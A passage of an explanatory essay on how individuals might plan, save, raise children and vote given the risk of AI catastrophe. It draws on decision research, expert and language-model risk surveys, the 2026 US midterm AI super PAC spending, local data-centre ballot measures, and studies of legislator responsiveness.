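Research on insurance helps to explain why. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) notes that the US government heavily subsidised flood insurance but still sold few policies. In laboratory experiments, people preferred to insure against likely, small losses and tended to turn down cover for unlikely, large ones, the opposite of what standard economic theory predicts. Many seemed to think of insurance as an investment, which makes a policy that never pays out look like a bad one.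 Most homeowners in a related survey hadn't considered how they would recover, and did not expect the government to rescue them.

Slovic and colleagues don't consider it stupid to ignore remote dangers, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and anyone who worried about every such danger would get nothing else done.

People in the experiments were more willing to protect themselves when they considered a risk over a longer period. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years, which makes insurance seem more worthwhile. Similarly, drivers viewed seat belts more favorably when they considered a one-in-three chance of a disabling injury over 50 years of driving than when they considered a chance of about one in 100,000 on a single trip. A communicator can make almost any yearly risk look large or small by choosing the period.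 A fair choice is the time over which the decision has effects, which is decades for a pension and a couple of years for canned food.

Another of their experiments gives a reason to be wary of kits sold as protection against AI. They described a vaccine to students in one of two ways. Some read that it protected half the people who took it from a disease that would strike 20% of the population. Others read that the disease had two equally likely strains, each striking 10%, and that the vaccine gave complete protection against one and none against the other. The vaccine cut the risk from 20% to 10% in both versions, but 40% of the first group and 57% of the second said they would take it. A kit sold as full protection against an AI-caused power cut could appeal for the same reason, while barely reducing the buyer's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

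### The case for a normal life

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, thinks that if people build human-level AI reasonably soon, it will very likely wipe out everything of value. Yet his advice in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) is mostly conventional. He says people should keep saving for retirement, avoid large debts other than a mortgage, and have children.

His first reason is that a normal future may still happen, and people who are not ready for it will feel the strain long before it arrives. He also argues that living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month, but not for years, and even the most pessimistic forecasts he has seen leave enough years for people to face the consequences. People who abandon ordinary life also find it harder to relate to others and to admit a mistake. Asked about "no regrets" steps, like stocking up on canned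 goods, he replies that any such steps are ones people should have taken anyway.

Mowshowitz recalls that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, did not pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live to use them. He thinks this may not have been crazy, given what they knew, but they turned out to need the money.

In *Personal AI Planning*, Jeff Kaufman expects very capable AI to make things either very good or very bad. He thinks his private choices will hardly matter in either case, since his savings would make little difference if everyone ends up rich or dead. So he plans for the possibility that AI changes the world less, saving for retirement and bringing up his children much as people did in the recent past.

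In decision theory, as Slovic and colleagues state it, a person choosing between two acts should ignore any outcome that is the same under both. This principle supports Kaufman's argument only for choices whose costs and benefits would both come after the catastrophe. The argument fails when the cost comes now and the benefit comes decades later, as with pensions and, to some extent, education. Someone who dies in 2040 after years of saving has had fewer holidays than someone who dies in 2040 after spending freely, so these choices depend on the probability of catastrophe.

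### What is a pension worth to someone who may not live to draw it?

Suppose a saver thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 1.05% a year, since (1 − 0.0105)¹⁰ ≈ 0.9. If that rate persists, her chance of getting through 30 years is 0.9³, or 72.9%. If she values money only when she survives to spend it, money due in 30 years is worth about 27% less to her.

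The 10% should include only catastrophes that would kill her or make money useless. Savings might be worth more than usual in a catastrophe she survives, such as a pandemic that wrecks the economy.

A loss of 27% is a reason to save less, but not to stop saving. Economists often assume that an extra euro is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Suppose this is true of a woman whose earnings must support her through a working life and a retirement of equal length, and whose savings just keep pace with prices. She would save half of her earnings if there were no risk, and the risk should lower that to 42%. The cut is modest because she will probably reach old age, and each euro she doesn't save will leave her poorer then.

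Job loss could easily outweigh this. Suppose that, if she survives, there is a chance q that AI has destroyed her earning power, and that an extra euro is then worth m times as much to her as it would otherwise be. Leaving investment returns aside, a euro saved is worth

0.729 × (1 − q + qm)

of a euro spent today. If she would have to live on a third of her expected income, m is 3 on the same assumption as before. The whole expression then reaches 1 when q is about 19%. Anyone who thinks job loss more likely than that has reason to save more because of AI, even with a 27% chance of not living to spend the money. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, expects wages to collapse, and in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024) he advises building up large savings for that reason. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task as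 well as people can.)

Higher returns could also make up for the risk. If her investments would normally earn 4% a year after inflation, a return of 5.1% would offset the 27%. In *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that share prices do not yet reflect the possibility that AGI will come soon, so people who expect it could gain by investing. But higher returns would also leave her richer in old age, when she would have less need of an extra euro, which weakens this reason to save.

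John-Clark Levin takes that last thought much further in *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* (2026). He tells readers to take the family trip to Italy now, because if AGI goes well they will be so much better off that the money saved will hardly matter, and if it goes badly they may be dead. He writes that anyone in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than to keep it until after 2050. By the formula, if the saver has a 40% chance of being five times as rich, m is one-fifth and a euro saved is worth only about 50 cents before returns.

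A reader replied that $1,000 might grow to $1 million by 2040, when there would be far better things to spend it on. Levin answered that most people have no investment with expected returns that high, and that governments would probably limit what the owners of capital could buy. Another reader pointed out that people outside the United States may need savings more, because their governments have no big AI companies to tax.

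These writers all take AI very seriously but give opposite advice. They disagree mainly about whether people who survive will be poorer or richer than they are now, and less about how likely they are to survive. Nobody knows the answer, which gives some weight to Mowshowitz's point that saving is easier to undo than spending. An American can empty a retirement account in about a week, owing tax plus a 10% penalty, but can't recover money already spent on a holiday.

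It is harder to establish what people do about this. *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes people who have given up on pensions because of AI, while Kaufman still saves as before. People who write about their pensions on such forums are far more worried about AI than the general public, so their stories show only that some people act on the risk. Someone who stops saving may also have had other reasons to spend the money.

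### Education and children

A degree also costs money now and pays off later. At the same 10% risk per decade, a four-year degree whose benefits are spread evenly over the next 40 years loses about 22% of its value. The pension loses more because none of its benefits arrive early. Whether anyone will still pay for what they learn matters more for most students.

In 2023, Mowshowitz thought learning to code was good advice whatever one expected from AI, because if AI destroyed the demand for programmers, they would have much bigger problems. That advice now looks less safe. AI systems have learned to do much of a programmer's routine work while life has otherwise stayed fairly normal, so a new graduate's main worry could be the lack of demand for programmers. Advice that seems to work in every future can still fail in one that its author did not consider. His more general suggestion, to stay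 flexible and be ready to change course, has held up better.

Parents face the same problem over a longer period. Julia Wise, in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, expects the usual path from good school to good college to career to change a lot within her children's lifetimes, but she doesn't know when. She notes that it would have been premature to stop teaching children blacksmithing in 1750, because factories took a long time to replace the old trades. She also mentions the many groups who wrongly expected the world to end, and she doesn't want to leave her children unprepared for a fairly normal future.

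People disagree sharply about whether the risk is a reason not to have children. Mowshowitz advises nearly everyone to have them, because children make the world better even if it then ends, and he would rather exist for a short time than never exist. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of his post has decided against having children because he or she would not want them to die early. If the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone were 10% per decade, a baby born today would have about a 17% chance of dying in it before turning 18. Two people could agree on that figure and still make opposite choices if they disagree about whether a short life is better than none.

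Levin offers a third view, that people should not rush. He expects fertility medicine to improve so much in the 2030s that having a baby in one's forties will be about as routine as it is now in one's thirties. This seems to be the riskiest item on his list. Someone who postpones a trip to Italy can usually go later, but a woman who waits for a treatment that doesn't arrive may no longer be able to have a baby.

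### Is it worth knowing if there is nothing to do?

The radon calculation left out the worry that information can cause. When a fact cannot change anything a person does, any distress it causes is a pure loss. Mowshowitz reasons similarly about whom to tell. He would not lie if his grandmother asked him on her deathbed whether there is a heaven, but he thinks it would be cruel to raise the subject if she had not asked and it was not affecting her decisions or her experience for the worse. He would also mostly leave people alone about AI if changing their minds would not help. He will not hide the risk from his children, but sees no use in telling them that they may not grow up.

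He advises people who are already distressed to treat AI as earlier generations treated nuclear war. Wise quotes C. S. Lewis making the same point about the atomic bomb in 1948: if it comes, let it find us doing "sensible and human things". She adds that this does not do justice to the effort to prevent such a future, but she finds it useful anyway. Neither of them offers evidence that thinking this way makes people less anxious. Some readers also want to know the truth about their situation even if they can't use it, and no decision formula includes the value of that knowledge to them.

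### Which probability should a planner use?

Planning depends on a probability more than the other two kinds of decision do. A kit of water and tinned food is worth having for many reasons, but someone deciding how much to save has to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about it.

Julian Kauk summarises the disagreement over the size of the risk in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. In a separate forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) gave estimates that differed by about a factor of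 ten.

The survey question set no date, so suppose that all the risk falls within the next 30 years and that money would be useless after a catastrophe. The woman who would save half her income if there were no risk should then save 49% at the median estimate (5%), 46% at the mean, and 23% at the top of the range (70%). She can ignore the difference between the median and the mean, which would affect her less than a change in her rent, but the difference between 5% and 70% would change how she lives.

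A reader who asks a chatbot how large the risk is will probably get an answer that makes the question look more settled than it is. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models, and their median estimate was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' estimates vary far less than the researchers' do, but that is weak evidence that they are right. 18% of the models' explanations cited surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, so the models may largely be repeating an average of what people have written. Kauk warns that they could give users the impression that humans agree when they don't.

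Mowshowitz tells readers to work out their own estimate of the risk before basing any big decision on it. That is hard for someone choosing a pension contribution, when even the people who build these systems disagree. A saver may do better to ask how high the probability would have to be to change her plan. On the assumptions above, it would have to pass about one in three before she cut her saving from half her income to 40%, and only certainty would justify saving nothing.

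## Can a vote be a decision about AI catastrophe?

Voting takes little effort and the ballot lists the options, so any contested race meets the first condition for facing a decision. The other conditions are harder to meet. The candidates have to differ on something that affects the risk, such as the rules for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), and the winner needs some power over those companies. A voter's beliefs about AI have to be able to change her choice, even though the candidates also differ on prices, immigration and many other issues. She also has to be able to find out where the candidates stand on AI.

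The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are a good test, because people who made their money from AI spent heavily both for and against regulating it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

### Did the candidates differ on rules for frontier developers?

The two main spenders are networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future gets most of its money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. It wants a single national framework with light rules. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants transparency requirements for frontier developers, export controls on advanced chips, and no federal law overriding the states' AI laws. The newsletter HR NEWS (2026) points out that this was a contest between two parts of the AI industry, each with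 commercial interests at stake.

It is harder to say how much the candidates differed. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first AI safety laws to pass a state legislature, and ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First $15 million for him, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit (2026) republished. He lost in June to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by about 39% to 35%. Voters could learn a lot about Bores's interest in AI from the campaign spending. But a voter who wanted to lower the risk, or to stop a law she thought harmful, needed to know how differently Lasher would act in Congress. If he would have voted the same way as Bores on every AI bill, the choice between them would have mattered much less for the risk than the advertising suggested.

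Two other sponsors of state AI laws won House seats in November with Public First's help. Scott Wiener's law in California, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), makes frontier developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. The law that Manny Rutinel sponsored in Colorado in 2024 is mainly about discrimination by automated systems, for instance in hiring. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign. His voters could therefore easily learn that he favoured regulation, but what they learned had little to do with catastrophe. The technology agenda on which Annie Andrews won a Senate seat in South Carolina also had little to do with catastrophe. It included protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools.

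Party is an imperfect guide too. Leading the Future backed both Democrats and Republicans. Public First backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. That subject is closer to AI catastrophe than most of what either party campaigned on.

### What do the win counts show?

Both networks claimed success after the election. The figures below come from the Bloomberg report, and Public First's spending total is self-reported.

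| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants | Stricter oversight | Light federal rules |
| Spent | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future spread its money widely and backed many candidates in safe seats, many of them with little record on AI, so the last row doesn't measure its influence. If a group picks 48 candidates who each have an 85% chance of winning anyway, it can expect about 41 victories without spending anything. The group's influence is the difference between each candidate's chance of winning with the money and without it, and nobody observes the chance without it.

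By late October, the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis of spending records by The Intercept, relayed by HR NEWS. Leading the Future lost most of the riskier contests, according to a WIRED report summarised in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Groups in its network spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

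But losses are no better than wins as a measure. Graham was running in a terrible year for Republicans and might have done worse without the money. A lawyer for the advocacy group Encode AI claims in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of the seat. That may be so, but Public First was also spending more for him than Leading the Future spent against him, which could explain his rise. Lasher also had advantages, including endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman, and $10 million from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg.

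The counts also leave out the money's effect on legislators who never lose a race. According to the magazine The Argument, Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that threatened to advertise against anyone who opposed the industry. If the threat leads a legislator to quietly drop a bill, the counts don't include her. The threat can also fail. After the Bores race, Brockman withdrew from a planned $25 million donation because so many OpenAI employees objected.

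A candidate can also accept donors' help, win, and then disagree with them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

### Could a voter find out where the candidates stood?

The advertisements were not much help to voters. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one of Leading the Future's first, for Chris Gober in a Republican primary in Texas. It called him a "Trump conservative" and praised him for promoting American technology investment in the race to beat China, but did not mention AI directly. A viewer would not have learned from it that people with money in AI had paid for it, or what Gober would do about frontier developers.

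The slogans are not much better. Leading the Future says it wants a "national regulatory framework" with "strong and smart guardrails", and a voter who favours regulation could easily take that for her own view. According to NOTUS reporters cited by HR NEWS, the phrase means blocking states from enforcing their AI laws. A supporter would say that one set of rules is better than fifty. A voter can better tell the two camps apart by asking whether a candidate would vote to override state AI laws and what, if anything, she would require of frontier developers instead.

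*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Newsweek published a scorecard of lawmakers' positions on AI before the election. The scorecard should help most with sitting members, since a challenger may have no record to score. Common Dreams reports that the progressive group Demand Progress built AI Money Watch, a website that uses federal filings to show whom Leading the Future supports and opposes. A voter who trusts one of the networks could vote for candidates it supports or against those it opposes. But the Donalds case shows that this approach can mislead, and a group's spending is least informative about candidates it backs mainly because it expects them to win.

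A voter could therefore find some relevant facts in an evening, at least in a race that had attracted attention. Most districts had no candidate like Bores or Wiener, and voters there would have had to infer a candidate's view on frontier developers from a sentence about innovation or about children and chatbots.

### Would the winner have power over frontier developers?

A new member of the House has one vote in 435. A federal AI law must also pass the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and then survive any presidential veto. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank wary of AI regulation, expects broad proposals from the new Democratic Congress to meet resistance from a White House that prefers light regulation. A spokesman for Leading the Future also noted the 60-vote requirement after the election.

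Bloomberg concludes that a determined opponent can stop or weaken a bill much more easily than its supporters can pass it. This matters to a group deciding where to spend, but less to an individual voter. A single Senate seat decides a bill's fate only when the bill has 59 of the 60 votes it needs from other senators, and the seat then matters as much to the bill's supporters as to its opponents.

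A majority in either chamber of Congress also controls that chamber's committees, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent. Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas. States can pass their own laws. The Cato Institute counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the last two sessions of state legislatures, and worries that a law passed in California or New York could in effect become a national rule, since developers do not build a separate model for each state. Voters who want such rules and voters who think they would do harm therefore have equally good reason to pay attention to their state legislators.

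Britain's general election of July 2024 was simpler in this respect. The Labour Party's manifesto, *Change*, promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had created an AI Safety Institute to test such models but had said it would not rush to regulate. So the two main parties differed on regulating these companies, and anyone could read about it in a free document. Labour then won a majority of more than 170 seats in a system with no filibuster or presidential veto.

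By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced the bill. A British voter who chose Labour for that promise had met every condition that an American voter struggles to meet, yet the bill was at best delayed. The promise was part of one sentence in a long manifesto, and few people can have based their vote on it, so ministers had little reason to hurry. Most of the developers are also American, so a British law could set terms for selling their models in Britain but would have less influence over how they train them. A voter estimating what a candidate's victory would change can multiply the effect of the promised law by the chance that it will pass.

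### Did AI change how people voted?

In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, which became the most quoted figure of the midterms on this subject. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, break it down into 23% "crucial" and 33% "major". The 23% is the better guide to how many voters might have switched sides over the issue.

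Reports describe the subject of the question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin write that voters were judging "data centers", the Cato Institute uses "AI and data centers", and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses "AI data centers", which it reports more than half of voters called a major factor. The CBS figure probably doesn't independently confirm NBC's, since both are likely to come from the same interviews. According to the Reuters report in The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, the research firm SSRS ran the exit polls for a group of news organisations that included the major television networks.

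When a question joins AI with data centres, we can't tell from the answers how many voters had catastrophe in mind, or even which way the issue moved their votes. A retired man whose electricity bill has gone up, a young programmer who can't find a job, a builder who wants the construction work, and a woman who thinks AI might kill her children could all answer "crucial". The same exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expect AI to do society more harm than good. That is closer to the subject, but "harm" covers layoffs and fake videos as well as mass death.

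When pollsters make people choose one issue, almost nobody chooses AI. Brent Buchanan, whose Republican firm Cygnal polled voters after the election, told a Newsweek event that AI came last among the issues that drove their vote, at 1%. A New York Times/Siena poll in October found that less than 1% considered AI and data centres the most important issue, and Gallup found them tenth out of 11, ahead of only climate change. NBC's single-choice question could not have detected voters who put AI first, because AI was not among the six issues it offered, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) ("Two in three Americans disapprove of Trump's performance"). The economy came first with 39%, followed by the state of democracy with 33%.

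The 56% and the 1% can both be right, because in the first kind of question people can call as many things major as they like. About nine in ten called the cost of living and government corruption each major, so 56% is low by comparison.

We would most like to know whether a voter would have chosen differently if the candidates had swapped positions on AI, but neither kind of question measures this. People who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor leaned towards the Democrats, but many of them would have voted Democratic anyway. No fact about AI could change how a committed supporter of either party votes in November, so even an accurate leaflet about the candidates' AI policies would not be relevant to her decision.

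In a primary, the candidates belong to the same party and agree on most things, so voters have fewer other differences to weigh against a difference over AI. In a safe seat, the primary is also the only contest whose result is in doubt. A voter who cares about AI catastrophe, or about preventing needless rules, therefore probably has more to decide in the primary than in the general election. This may be one reason both networks spent most of their money on primaries.

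### Can a town vote on the risk?

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, buildings full of computers that AI companies use to train and run their models. The side that wanted less development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

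These were unusually direct decisions, since each voter answered a question about one kind of building in one place. The measures varied widely in what they could stop. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts five full bans and twelve partial ones among the 27. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that several apply only to sites drawing more than 25 megawatts, or only for a period such as 180 days, and that state law often protects projects that are already approved. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, voters backed limits by about two to one in April, but the new rule does not affect the $15 billion campus that OpenAI and Oracle were already building there, according to Financial Radars' *Voters Oppose Data Centers in Pioneering Referendum* (2026). Governing reports that in Monterey Park, California, the developer had withdrawn three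 months before residents voted for a ban.

Catastrophe does not seem to have been the main motive. Voters talked about electricity bills, water, noise and the environment. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, also cites anger at the power of technology companies. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless". When told that data centres also run Netflix and satellite navigation, some replied that those already seemed to be working fine. These are good reasons for a town to refuse a data centre. A resident who votes on them is rather like the radon householder, because she will pay the electricity bill and hear the fans herself.

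The refusal's effect on the risk of AI catastrophe depends on what the developer does next. If it builds the same data centre in the next county, the risk does not change. If it builds abroad, American regulators may find it harder to see what the computers are being used for, which could raise the risk. If the project is cancelled or held up for years, AI development might slow a little, but that helps only if someone uses the time to make the technology safer. Someone who agrees with Joe Lonsdale that America must stay ahead of China would see the same delay as a danger. Many data centres have nothing to do with frontier models, and refusing one of those does not affect the risk.

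The evidence so far suggests that much of the construction will move. Analysts quoted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expect that projects may shift to other states, and say that slower building in the United States need not mean weaker demand for AI computing. The Cato Institute cites Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, but doesn't show that local votes caused the expansion. But an analyst at the property firm Cushman & Wakefield says in Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* that local resistance is slowing the market as well as making developers rethink their sites.

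A statewide moratorium on new data centres is harder for developers to avoid than a town's, because they cannot simply move to the next county. The new governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have all promised one, and Texas alone accounts for roughly a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the country by 2030. Analysts think tighter oversight is more likely than broad bans, so the votes for governor may matter less than the promises suggest.

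### What is one vote worth?

The chance of being decisive has a published estimate for a vote, but not for a letter or a march. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin calculated it for the 2008 US presidential election in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012). For each state, they multiplied the chance that the state would decide the election by the chance that, if it did, the vote there would be tied. The result averaged about 1 in 60 million across the country and was about 1 in 10 million in a few states, such as New Mexico and Virginia.

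Suppose that one candidate's victory would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, and that 8.2 billion people are alive. A voter who decided the election would then save 8.2 million lives in expectation. Multiplying by 1 in 60 million gives

(1/60,000,000) × 0.001 × 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.14 lives per vote.

Her own chance of dying falls by one in 60 billion. Using the values we assumed for the letter writer, that reduction is worth about a sixtieth of a cent to her, but an hour spent voting is still worthwhile if she values a stranger's life at more than about 1/46,000 of her own.

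The chance of casting the deciding vote is the best-supported number in this calculation. The 0.1 percentage points is invented, since nobody has estimated how much any election changes the risk. The table shows how much the result depends on that figure.

| Change in risk if her candidate wins | Expected effect of one vote |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 percentage points lower | 0.14 lives saved |
| 0.01 points lower | 0.014 lives saved |
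| 0.001 points lower | 0.0014 lives saved |
| None | Nothing |
| 0.01 points higher | 0.014 lives lost |
| 0.1 points higher | 0.14 lives lost |

Some readers can rule out the top row. A person who thinks the total risk is 0.01% cannot also think that an election lowers it by ten times that amount. By her estimate, the vote saves at most 0.014 lives, even if her candidate would remove the danger completely.

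As with the letter, a vote saves fewer lives in expectation when the voter is unsure whether it will lower or raise the risk. If she is 55% confident that her candidate would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and otherwise expects him to raise it by as much, her vote saves 0.014 lives in expectation. If she knew which candidate was safer, it would save 0.14, but the advertisements were little help in finding that out.

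There was no presidential race in November 2026, but we can make a similar calculation for a House seat. Suppose that 300,000 people vote in a close district, and that a candidate is equally likely to receive any number of votes from 40% to 60% of the total. There are about 60,000 possible results and one of them is a tie, so the chance that one vote decides the election is about 1 in 60,000, a thousand times the presidential figure. For a vote there to save 0.14 lives, the winner would have to lower the risk by only 0.0001 percentage points. A legislator like Wiener, who has already written a law for frontier developers, might conceivably do that, though we have no way to check. In a safe seat, a tie is so unlikely that a general-election vote is worth almost nothing by this calculation, whoever is running.

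In a town with 5,000 voters and the same spread of possible results, one vote has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding a data-centre measure. The chance is far lower where opponents win by two to one, as in Port Washington. For a vote on the measure to matter as much as a presidential vote, keeping the building out would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe by only one in 60 million. But it would not lower that chance at all if the developer built the same thing ten miles away.

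## What can a citizen do about regulation between elections?

Voters in some towns could decide on a data centre, but only members of Congress vote on a federal AI bill. Between elections, citizens can only try to influence them. In September, 64% of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But an opinion affects policy only if someone in power learns of it and has a reason to care. The table lists the main ways to make that happen, with rough costs.

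| Act | Cost | How it is supposed to reach policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing to or calling a legislator | A few minutes to an hour | The legislator learns what constituents want and worries about losing their votes |
| Commenting on a proposed rule | An hour or more | The agency learns of a problem and changes the rule |
| Signing a petition | About a minute | A large number of names attracts the press and sometimes earns an official reply |
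| Protesting | Half a day, plus travel | A crowd gets attention, recruits supporters and shows how strongly people feel |
| Talking to people one knows | An evening, perhaps an awkward one | Friends change their minds, then vote, write or march |

Of the things a citizen can do between elections, commenting on a proposed rule depends least on how many people take part. An American agency that proposes a rule must consider the comments it receives, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important one. A single engineer who points out that a testing rule would miss models used only inside a company could therefore get the rule changed, while 10,000 people who send the same form letter make only one point. But Congress has not yet passed a frontier-AI law, so there are no federal rules under such a law to comment on.

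### Do legislators listen to their constituents?

The best evidence on phone calls comes from Michigan, where the legislature was considering a bill in 2011 that would require schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) randomly assigned legislators to a control group or to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill, and connected those who agreed to help directly to their legislator. Legislators in the groups that got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. It passed by wide margins, so the calls did not decide the outcome.

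Sixty-five calls had no more effect than 22. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators rarely hear from constituents on most issues, so a handful of calls may be enough. But the Michigan legislature has only 148 members, too few to reveal a modest difference between the groups. The study also had no group with a target between 1 and 21 calls, so we can't tell whether one call would have been enough or all 22 were needed. If all 22 calls contributed equally, each caller had about a 1 in 180 chance of changing a legislator's vote, but if the first few calls produced the whole effect, the later callers made no difference.

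We can use this result to check the one-in-a-million chance we assumed earlier for a letter to a senator. We'll assume that a call to a member of Congress is a tenth as effective as one in Michigan, since a congressional office can get more than a thousand messages a week. We also assume a 1% chance that the member's vote decides whether the House passes the bill, and a 10% chance that the Senate and the president then let it become law. Multiplying these gives the call about a 1 in 1.8 million chance of getting the bill enacted. If the bill would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the call saves about four lives in expectation, half as many as the letter. Only the Michigan figure of 1 in 180 comes from data, so the estimates for the call and the letter may be close by luck.

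Bergan expects smaller effects on more publicised and polarised issues, and AI now gets far more attention than bullying did in Michigan. An earlier experiment of his, with emails to New Hampshire legislators, found a larger effect, about 20 points. But Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024) found that professional lobbyists had no significant effect on legislators' positions in four experiments in two states. Legislators may care more about people who can vote for them, but a few experiments on state bills can't establish that.

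Calls may also work because legislators don't know what their constituents think. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and sent the results for each district to a randomly chosen half of the legislature. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with opinion in their districts. Alexander Coppock later reanalyzed the data and concluded that the total effect was nearly twice as large because legislators influenced one another. But in *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2016) reported that a coding error had produced some of those results, so it is safer to rely on the original finding.

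Legislators learn different things from a survey than from a phone campaign. If most of a district opposes a bill but only its few keen supporters call, the legislator may misjudge the district's opinion. Citizens who think regulation would do harm therefore have a reason to call too, even when they believe that most of their neighbours agree with them.

### Do protests and conversations change anything?

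The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people march where many already feel strongly. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues used rainfall to address this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States that drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people. Rain kept people at home in some counties. After allowing for how likely rain was in each place, the researchers could treat that day's rain as random.

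Counties that stayed dry had larger rallies, and later had stronger local Tea Party groups and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms. Their members of Congress also voted more conservatively. Each additional protester brought in well over one additional Republican vote, which suggests that the rallies changed people's views as well as displaying existing ones.

Rain tends to fall on neighbouring counties together, so the study has fewer independent comparisons than counties. The Tea Party also had a friendly television network and a party that its new supporters could vote for. A march about AI catastrophe has no such network, and it has no such party because both parties are divided on the subject.

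The evidence on whether conversation changes people's minds is mixed. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. But when they reviewed 49 field experiments on campaigning in general elections (2018), their best estimate of the average persuasive effect was zero. Friends may persuade differently from canvassers, and most people have firmer views on political parties than on frontier developers, so a conversation about AI could be more or less effective than either result suggests.

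### Does public opinion count at all?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) compared what the US government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with what three groups wanted: people on middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups. Support among people on middle incomes predicted what happened when it was considered alone, but their estimated influence fell almost to zero once the model included the other two groups.

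The main criticism is that the middle class and the rich usually want the same policies, which makes it hard for the model to separate their influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the issues. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens and Page can reply that average citizens may win only when richer people happen to agree with them. That would be a weak form of influence, even though average citizens would still get the policies they want.

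The dispute matters less to a caller than it seems, because both sides rely on polls of what people think, while the Michigan experiment tested what happens when people act. Legislators may mostly ignore the average citizen's opinion and still respond to the few who call. Wealthy people and organised interests are also on both sides of the AI debate, as the rival super PACs showed, so citizens are less likely to face a united elite.

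### What have AI campaigns achieved?

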